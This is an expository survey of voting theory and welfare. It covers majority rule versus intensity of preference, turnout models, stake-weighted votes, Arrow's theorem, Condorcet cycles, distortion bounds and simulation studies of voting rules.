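No robust anonymous rule can use intensity. Suppose a rule picked B with probability 0.6 when a voter reported a stake of 3 in favour of B, but 0.5 when they reported a stake of 1. The voter would then report 3 even if their true stake were 1, so the probability must be the same for both reports. The same argument applies to each voter in turn, so the rule must ignore all reported stakes and use only the number of people on each side. An option's chance of winning also can't fall when it gains a supporter, or that supporter might do better by backing the other side.

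Majority rule is the best robust anonymous rule when people's preferences are independent or affiliated. Affiliation means, roughly, that the more one person gains from an option, the more likely others are to gain from it too. Schmitz and Tröger give the example of military spending, which most people favour more strongly when there is a threat.

With independent preferences, majority rule also does at least as well as any anonymous incentive-compatible rule that isn't robust. Supporters of B can't infer anything about what the others want from their own stakes, so they would all make whichever report gave B the best chance. An incentive-compatible rule must therefore give them all the same chance of winning, whether their stakes are large or small. Their expected utility then depends only on how often they get their way, which majority rule maximises by the Rae-Taylor theorem.

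The result changes if people in the minority tend to have more at stake. Suppose three people face one of two equally likely situations. In one, each person independently has a 90% chance of slightly preferring A, with a stake of 1, and a 10% chance of strongly preferring B, with a stake of 3. In the other, A and B are swapped. After a 2–1 vote, there is a 90% chance that the person in the minority has a stake of 3 and the other two have stakes of 1, so the minority's option is better by 1. There is a 10% chance that the person in the minority has a stake of 1 and the other two have stakes of 3, so the minority's option is worse by 5. On average, the minority's option is better by 0.4.

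Letting the minority win every 2–1 vote would be ideal, but no robust rule can do this, because an option would then lose by gaining a second supporter. The closest robust rule follows a unanimous vote and tosses a coin after a 2–1 split. It beats majority rule by an average of 0.2 units per split vote. Schmitz and Tröger proved that every environment of the kind they studied has a number m such that the best robust rule follows any majority of at least m people and otherwise tosses a coin. Depending on the environment, m can be anything from a bare majority to unanimity.

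Keeping the status quo gives the same expected utility as tossing a coin, as long as neither option is favoured in advance. This provides a welfare argument for supermajority rules, but only where members of losing minorities typically have more at stake than the people who outvote them, which has to be established case by case.

If robustness is not required, a more unusual rule does even better in the example. It picks B if an odd number of people vote for B, so the minority wins every 2–1 vote. Honest voting is still each person's best choice given the probabilities in the example. But a voter who learned how the others would vote could often gain by voting dishonestly, so the rule would be fragile in practice.

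In the results so far, people judge the rules before knowing their own preferences. If preferences are independent, everyone still prefers majority rule after learning their own, among incentive-compatible rules that treat all people alike and both options alike. If preferences are strongly correlated, some people may prefer a different rule. For example, in a group of three that usually agrees, a person with a very faint preference learns little from it about which way the other two lean. If the vote splits 2–1, that person is more likely to be in the minority than in the majority, so they would rather settle 2–1 splits by a coin toss.

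The case for majority rule under independence also depends on everyone having the same prospects. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, let the probabilities differ between people. Majority rule still maximises expected welfare with two voters, but with three or more, an anonymous rule that uses reported intensities can do better than any rule that only counts votes.

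Linking decisions is another way around the limit. Schmitz and Tröger cite a 2007 result by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein that incentive-compatible rules can get arbitrarily close to the greatest possible total welfare if they link enough independent, identical decisions. Storable votes and quadratic voting likewise discourage exaggeration by making voters give something up for influence on an issue.

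### Turnout as a signal of intensity

People can also show how much they care by taking the trouble to vote. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) models an election in which voting is voluntary and has a cost, such as lost time, that varies from person to person. People vote only to affect the result, so someone with a stake of v votes if the cost is less than v times the probability that their vote changes the result.

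Let λ be the share of people who support A, and let v_A and v_B be the average stakes of A's and B's supporters. Let π_A be the probability that one more vote for A would change the result, and π_B the same for B. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an A supporter with a stake of v votes with probability v·π_A, so the average turnout among A's supporters is v_A·π_A. The same reasoning applies to B, and the ratio of expected votes is

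(votes for A)/(votes for B) = [λv_A / (1 − λ)v_B] × [π_A/π_B].

The fraction λv_A/(1 − λ)v_B compares the total stakes on the two sides. The fraction π_A/π_B favours the side that expects fewer votes, because that side is more likely to be one vote behind, when an extra vote is useful, than one vote ahead.

The side with the larger total stake must therefore expect more votes. If A had the larger total stake but expected fewer votes, both fractions on the right would be greater than 1 while the ratio on the left would be less than 1, which is impossible.

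In a large election, a single vote is very unlikely to change the outcome, so only people with voting costs close to zero vote. Almost any smooth distribution of costs is roughly uniform over that narrow range, so the result does not depend on the exact distribution. Krishna and Morgan also proved that the probability that the side with the larger total stake wins approaches 1 as the electorate grows.

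In their most extreme example, 90% of the population favours A and 10% favours B. If everyone has to vote, A wins easily. If voting is voluntary and takes effort, B wins a large election as long as its supporters have more than nine times as much at stake. If they have twelve times as much at stake, the equations imply that they vote at about eleven times the rate of A's supporters, and B gets about 55% of the vote. The ratio is below twelve because an extra vote for A, the trailing side, is slightly more likely to change the result.

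Supermajority rules do not have this property. If A needs two-thirds of the vote, the stakes of B's supporters count four times as much as the stakes of A's supporters. A needs twice as many votes as B to win. Near that threshold, a vote for B is also about twice as likely as a vote for A to change the result, which draws more of B's supporters to the polls.

The published version of the paper has more qualifications. Krishna and Morgan (2015) allowed the size of the electorate to vary much more and gave conditions on the distributions of stakes, costs and electorate sizes under which the result holds. They showed that without those conditions, a large election can pick the option with the smaller total stake.

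### How well the model fits actual turnout

The model predicts far lower turnout than real elections have. In the example with stakes of 12 and 1, if the electorate has 100 million people and the highest cost of voting equals a B supporter's stake, the model predicts that only about 1,100 people vote. If the highest cost is a thousandth of that stake, it still predicts only about 2,400. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025) puts turnout in US presidential elections over the past ninety years at about 52% to 62%.

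High turnout also limits how far abstention can correct a majority vote. Even if everyone in a 10% minority votes, the minority wins only if fewer than one in nine of the majority do, which would put total turnout below 20%. At 55% turnout, a minority needs more than 27.5% of the electorate to have any chance. Correction is more plausible in a case like Brighouse and Fleurbaey's example, where a 40% minority with high stakes faces a 60% majority with low stakes. The minority wins if the majority's turnout is less than two-thirds of the minority's. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also warn that abstention can distort a decision by leaving important interests under-represented.

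One likely reason the model differs from reality is that people vote for reasons other than changing the result, such as a sense of duty. A person whose sense of duty outweighs the cost of voting will vote however small their stake, so their turnout doesn't show how strongly they prefer one option. Krishna and Morgan exclude such voters by assuming that practically everyone has a positive net cost of voting.

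In Meir and Ghalme's model, each side may have some core supporters for whom voting has no net cost. If everyone else accurately judges their chance of changing the result, only core supporters vote in a very large election. The side with more core supporters then wins, even if most people prefer the other side or the other side has the larger total stake.

The assumption that voting costs are unrelated to preferences matters just as much. If B's supporters typically face twice the costs of A's, perhaps because they live further from a polling station or lose wages by voting, their stakes count for half as much in the same equations. In the 90/10 example, B's total stake of 120 units per hundred people would count as 60, less than A's 90, so A would win. Voluntary voting then favours people who can vote easily as well as those who care a lot.

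Meir and Ghalme also considered voters who misjudge their influence, which seems realistic. They cite a large field experiment, published in 2020, in which people greatly overestimated the chance of a close result. Suppose people who expect a tie think their vote has a substantial chance of mattering, however large the electorate, but this belief fades if one side has a clear lead. Then many people can vote even in a very large election, but only if the result is close.

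For example, suppose 60% of the population prefers A and 40% prefers B, half of B's supporters always vote, and everyone else's voting costs are spread evenly from zero to the value they put on winning. If A had a clear lead, people with high costs would stop voting. More of them support A, so the lead would shrink. If voters believe strongly enough in their influence near a tie, turnout settles near 60%, with each side getting votes from about 30% of the population.

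Whether A then wins depends on how strongly people's sense of influence responds to the expected margin. If it responds strongly enough relative to the effect of electorate size, A's narrow lead is large compared with the random variation in votes, and A almost certainly wins. If the response is below a sharp threshold, A and B are about equally likely to win. In another equilibrium, only B's core supporters vote, and B wins.

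These results compare numbers of supporters, not total stakes, so they do not directly test the utilitarian claim. But they weaken the argument that voluntary turnout reliably corrects for unequal stakes. Turnout probably depends partly on how strongly people care about the outcome, but it also depends on duty, convenience and mistaken beliefs about how close the election is.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

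A more direct solution is to give people votes in proportion to their stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey proved that if everyone votes for the option that is better for them, weighted majority rule ranks the options by total welfare. Option A beats B if the stakes of the people who gain from A add up to more than the stakes of the people who lose from it. Since each stake is the difference between a person's utilities under the two options, this happens exactly when the sum of utilities is higher under A than under B.

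The theorem also applies to more than two options compared in pairs, provided that officials set new weights for each pair. With equal votes, such comparisons can produce a majority cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Three voters with these utilities are enough:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 4 | 6 |

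With one vote each, every option loses to another by 2 to 1. If votes are weighted by stakes, A beats B by 12 to 3, A beats C by 10 to 3, and C beats B by 4 to 2. Each margin equals the difference in total welfare between the two options, which is 13 for A, 6 for C and 4 for B. Cycles are impossible under this rule because it ranks the options by their totals.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that someone could measure people's stakes and still need a vote to find the best option, because a stake is the size of a person's interest but not its direction. A town council may know that people living beside a proposed park will be affected more than people across town, without knowing which of them want it.

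This reply works best when a person would gain as much from a good outcome as they would lose from a bad one. But a neighbour might gain 10 units from the park if they like parks and lose only 2 if they don't. *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”* (Azrieli, 2015) shows how to choose weights in such cases when preferences are independent. Let aᵢ be the amount person i can expect to gain from A if they prefer it, and bᵢ the amount they can expect to lose from A if they prefer B. Option A is better on average if the a's of its supporters add up to more than the b's of its opponents. Adding the supporters' b's to both sides turns this into a weighted vote in which person i has weight aᵢ + bᵢ, and A wins if its supporters' total weight exceeds the sum of everyone's b's. The neighbour would have a weight of 12. To set up this vote, officials need only estimate what each person stands to gain or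 lose. They don't need to know which option each person prefers.

Pivato (2013) showed in *Statistical utilitarianism* that very noisy data on individual utilities can be enough to estimate total welfare accurately in a large population, under certain statistical conditions. Random errors tend to cancel out, but an official who consistently underestimates what one group has to lose would still bias the estimate. Asking people to report their own stakes doesn't solve this problem, because they would have a reason to exaggerate.

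In practice, institutions use rough proxies for people's stakes. Companies usually give shareholders votes in proportion to their shares, and local governments let only residents vote, which gives everyone else a weight of zero. Azrieli also mentions ancient Rome, where the votes of the rich counted for more, partly on the theory that they had more to lose. That argument fails if stakes are supposed to reflect human flourishing, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey intend, because money at risk is a poor measure of it.

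### The price of equal votes

Azrieli mainly asked how much welfare a group loses by giving everyone the same vote. This loss, called the price of "one person, one vote", is the percentage by which expected welfare is lower under the best anonymous rule than under the best rule of any kind.

Suppose that three people are each equally likely to prefer either option, independently, and that each gains their stake if their preferred option wins and nothing if it loses. With equal votes, each person gets their way 75% of the time. If the stakes are 2, 2 and 1, expected welfare is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. Weighting votes by stake makes no difference, because any two people still outvote the third, so equal votes lose no welfare. If the stakes are 3, 1 and 1, equal votes again produce 3.75. Weighted votes let the person with a stake of 3 decide every time, while the other two each get their way half the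 time, for an expected total of 4. Equal votes therefore produce about 6% less welfare than weighted votes.

If everyone is equally likely to prefer A, making stakes more unequal without changing their total never lowers the price. The price is highest when each person has a one-half chance of preferring A, and lower when a landslide is likely, because a large majority usually also has the larger total stake. If some people are more likely than others to prefer A, making stakes more equal can raise the price.

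Equal votes do worst when one person has practically all the stake. The best rule would let that person decide, but in a large group equal votes give them their way only slightly more than half the time. In the published version, Azrieli's *The price of 'one person, one vote'* (2018), losing counts as zero, as in the example above, and equal votes lose a share of the best rule's welfare that approaches 50% as the group grows. In the 2015 draft, losing counts as minus the stake, so a coin toss is worth zero on average, and the share lost approaches 100% and is already about 99% with 10,000 voters.

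The two figures describe the same situation, but the 50% is a share of all the welfare at stake, including what people would get from a coin toss, while the 100% is a share of the improvement over a coin toss. The choice of measure also matters in less extreme cases. Suppose half of a large electorate has a stake of 10 and the other half a stake of 1, and preferences are independent and evenly divided. Equal votes then lose about 23% of the improvement over a coin toss that weighted votes could achieve. The loss is close to zero as a share of all the welfare at stake, because with so many independent voters no rule improves much on a coin toss.

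Equal votes may not reduce total welfare over many decisions, even if they reduce it in some of them. A constitution usually sets one rule for many issues, and someone with a large stake in one may have a small stake in the next. Azrieli points out that equal votes are optimal if the rule can't change from issue to issue and nobody systematically has higher stakes than others. The argument does not apply when some people consistently have more at stake, and a good average outcome does little to help a persistent minority.

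## Theorems and simulations for three or more options

With two options and no tie, one of them always has a majority behind it, and the open question is whether it is the better one. With three or more, there may be no option that a majority prefers to each of the others. The majority cycle in the earlier example of votes weighted by stakes was such a case. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) sets out the same rankings:

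| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Condorcet described such cycles in the same 1785 essay as his jury theorem. This cycle leaves the group without a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes. If the group votes on two options and then pits the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

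One option can still be best when majority preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example, A had by far the greatest total utility, though other utilities that fit the same rankings would make B or C best.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings avoids this trouble. He looked for a rule that turns the voters' rankings into a ranking for the group and meets five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice sets out:

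| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | Majority voting restricted to voters who agree on a left-right order |
| Ordering | The group's ranking is complete and has no cycles | Pairwise majority voting |
| Weak Pareto principle | If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group | A ranking fixed in advance |
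| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B | The Borda count |
| Non-dictatorship | No single voter's strict preferences always prevail | Following one voter |

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are at least three options and two voters.

A case with three voters shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose a rule treats all voters alike and all options alike, which is stricter than ruling out a dictator. By independence, every 2–1 split must then have the same kind of result: the majority prevails, the minority prevails, or the options tie. In the cycle above, all three pairs split 2–1, so the group's ranking would run in a circle if either the majority or the minority always prevailed. Every 2–1 split must therefore produce a tie. Now suppose two voters rank the options A, B, C and the third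 ranks them B, C, A. A ties with both B and C, so B and C must tie with each other. But all three voters prefer B to C, so the Pareto principle requires the group to prefer B. Arrow's theorem shows that relaxing the equal treatment of voters and options resolves the conflict only if one voter becomes a dictator.

Nitzan and Nitzan point out in *Balancing Democracy* that the independence condition makes the group disregard both how strongly people feel about two options and how those options compare with the rest. The Borda count uses some of this information. With four options, it gives 4 points to a voter's first choice, 3 to the second, 2 to the third and 1 to the last, and the option with the most points wins. A voter who ranks two other options between A and B therefore affects the contest between A and B more than a voter who ranks A and B next to each other. The points are a crude substitute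 for intensity, since a voter may prefer their first choice to their second strongly or only slightly.

It also makes the result between two options depend on how voters rank the others. Suppose 8 voters rank four options Z, X, Y, W, 6 rank them X, Z, W, Y, and one ranks them Y, X, Z, W. Z wins with 52 points to 51 for X. If the last voter changes their ranking to X, Y, W, Z, X wins by 52 to 51, although nobody has changed their mind about whether X is better than Z.

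The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as proof that populist democracy is impossible. Amartya Sen concluded more narrowly that rankings contain too little information for good social choices. Giving each person a utility scale does not escape the theorem if the scales cannot be compared between people. But if differences in utility are comparable, the sum of utilities meets counterparts of all five conditions. It ranks all the options without cycles, it rises when everyone gains, its ranking of A and B depends only on people's utilities under A and B, and no single person dictates it. So the theorem is no objection to maximising total welfare. It also does not show how often a given voting rule goes wrong, since a rule fails a condition if it violates it for even one set of ballots.

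### The median voter theorem

Cycles cannot occur if voters' preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be lined up from left to right so that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of such voters, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. Any option to its left loses to it because the median voter and all voters whose favourites lie further right prefer the median voter's favourite, and together they are a majority. The same argument applies to options on its right.

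Suppose five villagers want to spend 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 thousand dollars on a hall. The median, 30, beats any other figure in a majority vote. Whether it also gives the village the smallest total loss depends on how quickly people's losses grow as spending moves away from their ideal. If each person loses one unit for every thousand dollars, the total loss is 110 at the median and 120 at the mean, which is 40. If losses grow with the square of the distance, the total is 5,500 at the median and 5,000 at the mean. The mean is then better for the village, but 30 still beats 40 by three votes to two, because the median does not depend on how far above it the fifth villager's ideal is. The same gap between median and mean appears in theories of how much redistribution voters choose.

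Preferences over a tax rate or a budget may well be single-peaked, but many decisions involve several issues at once. Some theorists have suggested that discussion can help by leading people to see a decision along one shared dimension. Evidence from deliberative polls, which question participants before and after group discussion, is consistent with this.

Single-peaked preferences also make it possible to remove the incentive to vote dishonestly, by choosing the median of the voters' favourites. Majority rule also removes it when there are only two options. But Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that, when voters can rank the options in any order, any rule that always selects one winner from rankings, can select at least three different options and has no dictator must sometimes reward a voter for submitting a false ranking. In the Borda example above,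 the last voter prefers X to Z and gets X by pretending to like Z least. In practice, voters may not know enough about other people's ballots to find a lie that would help them. Some strategic votes are also fairly innocent, as when supporters of a minor candidate back the major candidate they like better.

### How often cycles occur

Researchers use the term "impartial culture" for the assumption that every ranking is equally likely for every voter. Under this assumption, three voters ranking three options produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%. In a very large electorate the figure is about 8.8%, and it rises with the number of options.

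Cycles are much rarer in political elections. *BallotRank* (2026) examined 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and found a Condorcet winner in all but two. Under impartial culture, about 47 out of 538 large three-candidate elections would lack one. Real voters favor some rankings over others, and in a large electorate even slight leanings usually settle every pairwise contest. Cycles seem more common outside politics. *BallotRank* also examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service and found a Condorcet winner in only 73.6% of them. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found one in 86% of a varied collection that included Formula 1 results, but in only 37% of its rankings of cities.

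*Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) analysed one of the rare political cases, an election for school director in Oakland, California. In pairwise comparisons, Hutchinson beat Resnick, Resnick beat Manigo, and Manigo beat Hutchinson. Hutchinson won the ranked-choice count, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots. Manigo would have won if Resnick had not stood.

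A voting rule can fail to pick the Condorcet winner even when there is one. If 34% of voters rank the options X, Y, Z, 33% rank them Y, Z, X and 33% rank them Z, Y, X, plurality voting picks X, although Y is the Condorcet winner and 66% of voters prefer it to X. Across the varied 2022 collection, ranked-choice counting selected the Condorcet winner 94% of the time when there was one, and plurality and Borda each did so 88% of the time. Ranked-choice voting has done even better in American political elections, where *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that it almost always elects the Condorcet winner.

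### Distortion

A Condorcet winner can still be a poor choice, as can the winner under any other rule that uses only rankings. In 2006 Procaccia and Rosenschein proposed measuring how poor the choice can be by the rule's distortion. Distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total welfare to that of the option the rule picks, across all sets of ballots and all voter utilities consistent with them.

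If utilities could take any value, this ratio would have no limit, because one voter might care enormously. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, therefore assume that each voter's utilities for all the options sum to 1, as if everyone had the same number of points to distribute. This removes some differences in stakes, but with two options a voter's stake can still be anything from 0 to 1.

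Suppose 51 voters slightly prefer A, with utilities of just over 0.5 for A and just under 0.5 for B. The other 49 strongly prefer B, with utilities of 1 for B and 0 for A. Total welfare is about 25.5 under A and 25.5 + 49 = 74.5 under B. Majority rule picks A, although B would produce about 2.92 times as much welfare. This ratio approaches 3 as the vote approaches an even split.

Choosing B instead would be slightly riskier, because the 51 might be the ones who care fully, making A 3.08 times as good as B. A coin toss has a better guarantee, because its expected welfare is 50 in either case, so the best option is never more than about 1.5 times as good as the toss. This is why much of the research on distortion concerns lotteries, even though few electorates would accept one.

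More options make the problem worse. Suppose 100 voters choose among four options. A is the first choice of 34 voters, B of 33 and C of 33, and everybody ranks M second. M beats each of the others by about two to one, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it also wins the Borda count. But if each voter values their first choice at 1 and the rest at 0, M's total welfare is 0 and A's is 34. If each voter instead values their first two choices at 0.5 each and the rest at 0, M's total is 50 and A's is only 17. The ballots are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine whether M or A is better for welfare.

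Because M might be worth nothing, any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner has unlimited distortion in this model. Plurality's distortion is at most m² when there are m options. With n voters, the plurality winner has at least n/m first places, and a first choice is worth at least 1/m to each of those voters, so the winner's welfare is at least n/m², while no option's welfare can exceed n. No rule without a lottery has distortion that grows more slowly than m².

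With lotteries, distortion can be kept from growing faster than the square root of m, the number of options. To see why lotteries cannot do better, suppose that 1,000 voters face 100 options and form ten groups of 100, each with a different first choice. Any lottery must give at least one of these ten options a probability of 0.1 or less. Suppose that the group behind that option cares only about that option, while the other 900 voters are indifferent between all the options. That option then has a welfare of 109 and every other option has 9. The lottery's expected welfare is at most 19, so the ratio is at least 5.7. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, found the first lottery whose distortion never grows faster than the square root of m. Their method first finds sets of options that represent voters fairly, since the worst losses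 come from ignoring a large group that cares a lot.

These growth rates exaggerate the danger when there are few options. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) computed exact figures for lotteries based on rank scores with up to five options, and found them significantly better than the general bounds. They also proved that the worst case is always all-or-nothing, meaning each voter values their top few options equally and the rest at zero. Any utilities that fit a ranking are an average of such patterns, and an average cannot be worse than its worst component. Real ballots often have a structure that rules out the most damaging examples.

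### Spatial preferences

The bounds are far lower if voters and options are points in some space and each voter's loss from an option equals the distance between them. Researchers call this metric distortion. The voting rule uses only the rankings, and the aim is to keep the total loss low in every arrangement of points consistent with those rankings.

Suppose that one voter prefers A, another prefers B, and the rule picks A. The first voter might be halfway between A and B, at a distance of 1 from each, while the second is at B. The voters' total distance from A is then 1 + 2 = 3, and their total distance from B is 1. Every rule without a lottery therefore has a distortion of at least 3. A coin toss between A and B would give an expected total distance of 2.

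A Condorcet winner's average distance from voters is at most three times that of the best option. Let W be the Condorcet winner, O the best option and D the distance between them. Anyone who prefers W to O must be at least D/2 from O, or they would be closer to O than to W. At least half the voters prefer W, so the average distance to O is at least D/4. Choosing W instead of O adds no distance for these voters and at most D for anyone else, so the average rises by at most D/2. That is no more than twice the average distance to O, so the average distance to W is at most three times the average distance to O.

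A Condorcet winner may not exist, but some rules achieve 3 for any set of ballots. One is Plurality Veto, in which each option starts with a score equal to its number of first places, and voters take turns removing a point from their least favourite option that still has any.

The best guarantee for lotteries was 2.753 in 2024 and has fallen several times in 2026, including to 2.1441 in *Draw, Then Draw* (2026). Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) achieved the lowest so far, 2.1248, in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, and no lottery can guarantee better than about 2.1126. Such lotteries may give some chance to candidates whom most voters find unacceptable. In *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) proved that a lottery over only two candidates can always beat 3, though their general proof guarantees a minute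 improvement. If some candidate is the first choice of half the voters, two candidates are enough to reach 7/3.

| Type of preferences | Best rule without a lottery | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities that sum to 1, m options | grows as m² | grows as √m |
| Distances in a space | 3 | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

One row compares utilities and the other compares costs. The spatial model also restricts stakes, because nobody's stake in a choice between A and B can exceed the distance between them. If the options are far apart, a voter with a small stake must be some way from both. Suppose 51 voters with stakes of 1 choose A over the opposition of 49 with stakes of 10, as in the example that opened the discussion of welfare. A and B must then be at least 10 apart, so each supporter of A is at least 4.5 from A and 5.5 from B. If the supporters of B are exactly at B, the total costs are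 at least 719.5 for A and 280.5 for B, a ratio of 2.6. The loss is still 439 units, but it looks smaller as a ratio because both totals include costs that people would bear under either option.

### When a Condorcet winner maximises welfare

Distortion describes the worst utilities consistent with a set of ballots. Pivato instead studied large populations whose utilities follow some statistical pattern. For any two options A and B, each voter's gap is their utility under A minus their utility under B. A majority prefers A if the median gap is positive, and A has the higher total welfare if the mean gap is positive. Majority rule therefore picks the better option exactly when the median and the mean have the same sign. In the example with stakes of 1 and 10, the median gap is +1 and the mean is −4.39.

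If the majority prefers the option with greater total welfare in every pair, cycles are impossible and the option with the greatest total welfare is the Condorcet winner. The majority is sure to have this preference if, for each pair, the mean gap in voters' utility between the two options is larger than the standard deviation of the gaps. The difference in average welfare is then large compared with the disagreement between voters.

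Pivato then supposed that each voter's utilities are an independent draw from one distribution. If, for every pair of options, the mean and median utility gaps in that distribution have the same sign, the probability that the Condorcet winner is best approaches 1 as the population grows. Normal distributions meet this condition as long as the options have different average utilities. In one numerical example with seven options and 10,000 voters, the probability is at least 97.5%.

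A similar result holds when voters' ideal points lie in a space with any number of dimensions. If the points are spread symmetrically around a centre, as in a normal distribution, the option nearest the centre both wins majority support and gives the highest total welfare. The median and mean coincide at the centre, so the problem in the village hall example, where one villager's ideal was far above the others, does not arise. Pivato (2015) published these findings separately in *Condorcet meets Bentham* and concluded that, in such populations, any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner will select the utilitarian outcome.

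Scoring rules, which award points for each position in a ranking, can do equally well under a different assumption. The rankings can have any distribution, but the strength of a voter's preferences must be unrelated to which ranking they hold. The best score for each position is then the average utility of an option in that position. With three options and a symmetric distribution of utilities, this is the Borda count. With seven options and normally distributed utilities, the best scores are 1, 0.56, 0.26, 0 and so on down to −1, whereas Borda's are evenly spaced at 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 and so on. Voters in such a population feel strongly about their best and worst options and care less about the order of those in the middle.

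If voters instead divide options into good and bad, with little between, approval voting is almost certain to select the best option when the population is large. Under approval voting, people vote for every option they consider good enough. In the four-option example, this method would elect M if everyone approved their first two choices, and A if everyone approved only their first.

### Simulations of voting rules

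Simulations estimate how much welfare a rule achieves on average. Bordley (1983) and Merrill (1984) ran some of the earliest. A simulation usually draws random utilities for each voter, works out the ballots and applies several rules to them, over many elections. Social utility efficiency is the winner's average advantage over an option picked at random, as a percentage of the best option's advantage. A rule that always selects the best option scores 100%, and a random choice scores zero. According to Boutilier and colleagues, this early work found that plurality produces less welfare than other rules.

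The efficiency of a scoring rule can be derived with simple algebra when the electorate is very large and all utilities are independent draws from the same distribution. It equals the correlation between the points a voter gives an option and that option's utility to the voter, both measured relative to the voter's average. The table compares a uniform distribution, in which all utilities between 0 and 1 are equally likely, with an exponential one, in which most utilities are low and a few are very high.

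| Number of options | Plurality, uniform | Borda, uniform | Plurality, exponential | Borda, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 87% | 72% | 75% |
| 5 | 65% | 91% | 72% | 79% |
| 10 | 50% | 95% | 68% | 83% |

With uniform utilities, plurality gets worse as options are added because it ignores everything below the first choice, while Borda improves because longer rankings contain more information. Boutilier and colleagues proved that no voting rule based only on rankings does better than Borda in this case. With exponential utilities, the first choice matters much more than the others, and Borda's advantage over plurality shrinks.

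Rescaling each voter's uniformly distributed utilities so that the best option is worth 1 and the worst 0 raises efficiency with three options to 82% for plurality and 95% for Borda. The ballots stay the same, but voters no longer differ in how much they have at stake overall.

These percentages can make small losses look large. When a million voters have independent uniform utilities for five options, each option's average utility is very close to 0.5, and the best option's is only about 0.5003 on average. Plurality's 65% and Borda's 91% are shares of that 0.0003 difference. Pivato objects to impartial culture for this reason, because it makes the choice of rule almost irrelevant to welfare.

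Later work has used less artificial populations. Boutilier and colleagues tested scoring rules on a random utility model and a real data set, and found that several, including Borda, lose very little welfare on average. Holliday and Pacuit estimated expected social utility with voters and candidates placed in multidimensional spaces. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) reviews this and other spatial studies.

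Nitzan and Nitzan compared majority rule, Borda and plurality by a standard other than welfare. They measured how far each rule departs from a principle it violates, either respect for majorities or respect for intensity of preference. Plurality ranked first, majority rule second and Borda last, nearly the reverse of what the welfare results suggest. But they measured intensity by the points that each scoring rule assigns, so their ranking does not show which rule leaves people better off.

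### Why worst cases and random populations give different answers

In a worst-case analysis, the utilities are chosen after the ballots to make the result as bad as possible for total welfare, so the winner's supporters are nearly indifferent and the loser's supporters care intensely. In most random populations, how strongly people care is unrelated to which side they are on, so in a large electorate the average stakes on the two sides are about equal and the larger side usually has the larger total.

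The majority can pick the worse option even in a large random population. Suppose that each voter has a 51% chance of gaining 1 unit from A and a 49% chance of losing 10. The median and mean gaps then have opposite signs, and as the population grows, the probability that the majority picks the worse option approaches 1. Pivato's theorems rule out such cases by assumption, but such cases could arise wherever a policy brings small benefits to many people and large losses to a few.

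The wider the margin, the more unequal the stakes must be for the losing option to be better. In a 55–45 vote, the losing side's average stake must be more than 1.22 times the winning side's. In a 70–30 vote, it must be more than 2.33 times as large. Close votes are therefore weak evidence about welfare unless there is reason to think the stakes on both sides are similar.

The way people vote also matters. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2011) studied plurality voting in which each voter's utilities sum to 1 and the voter randomly picks an option, choosing each with probability equal to its utility. An option's expected number of votes then equals its total welfare. In the 51–49 example, the nearly indifferent voters would split about evenly, and B would win by about 74.5 votes to 25.5. They had software agents in mind, and people are unlikely to vote exactly this way. But if people with weak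 preferences vote more erratically, an election result contains some information about the intensity of preferences that a sincere ranking would not.

Researchers can use election records to determine how often cycles occur and how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner, but not how often that winner is best for the voters, because the records don't show how much each voter stands to gain or lose. Pivato therefore treats the distribution of utilities in real societies as an empirical question whose answer may differ from one decision to the next.

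## Models of voters whose interests and information differ

The theorems above treat a vote either as a judgement about which option is correct or as an accurate report of what the voter stands to gain. Real voters often want different things and are also unsure which option would give them what they want. Landlords and tenants who vote on a housing tax have opposed interests, and neither group may know whether the tax will raise or lower rents. As the economist McMurray points out, people who disagree only because they have different information might come to agree after enough discussion. People with opposed interests may still disagree even when they know all the facts.

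### Voters who mistake their own interests

The political scientist Nicholas Miller extended Condorcet's jury theorem to conflicting interests in a 1986 chapter, *Information, Electorates, and Democracy*. In his model, each person votes for the option they think is better for themselves, but may be wrong. The group succeeds if it picks the option that is better for most people. When everyone has the same stake, this is also the option with the higher total welfare.

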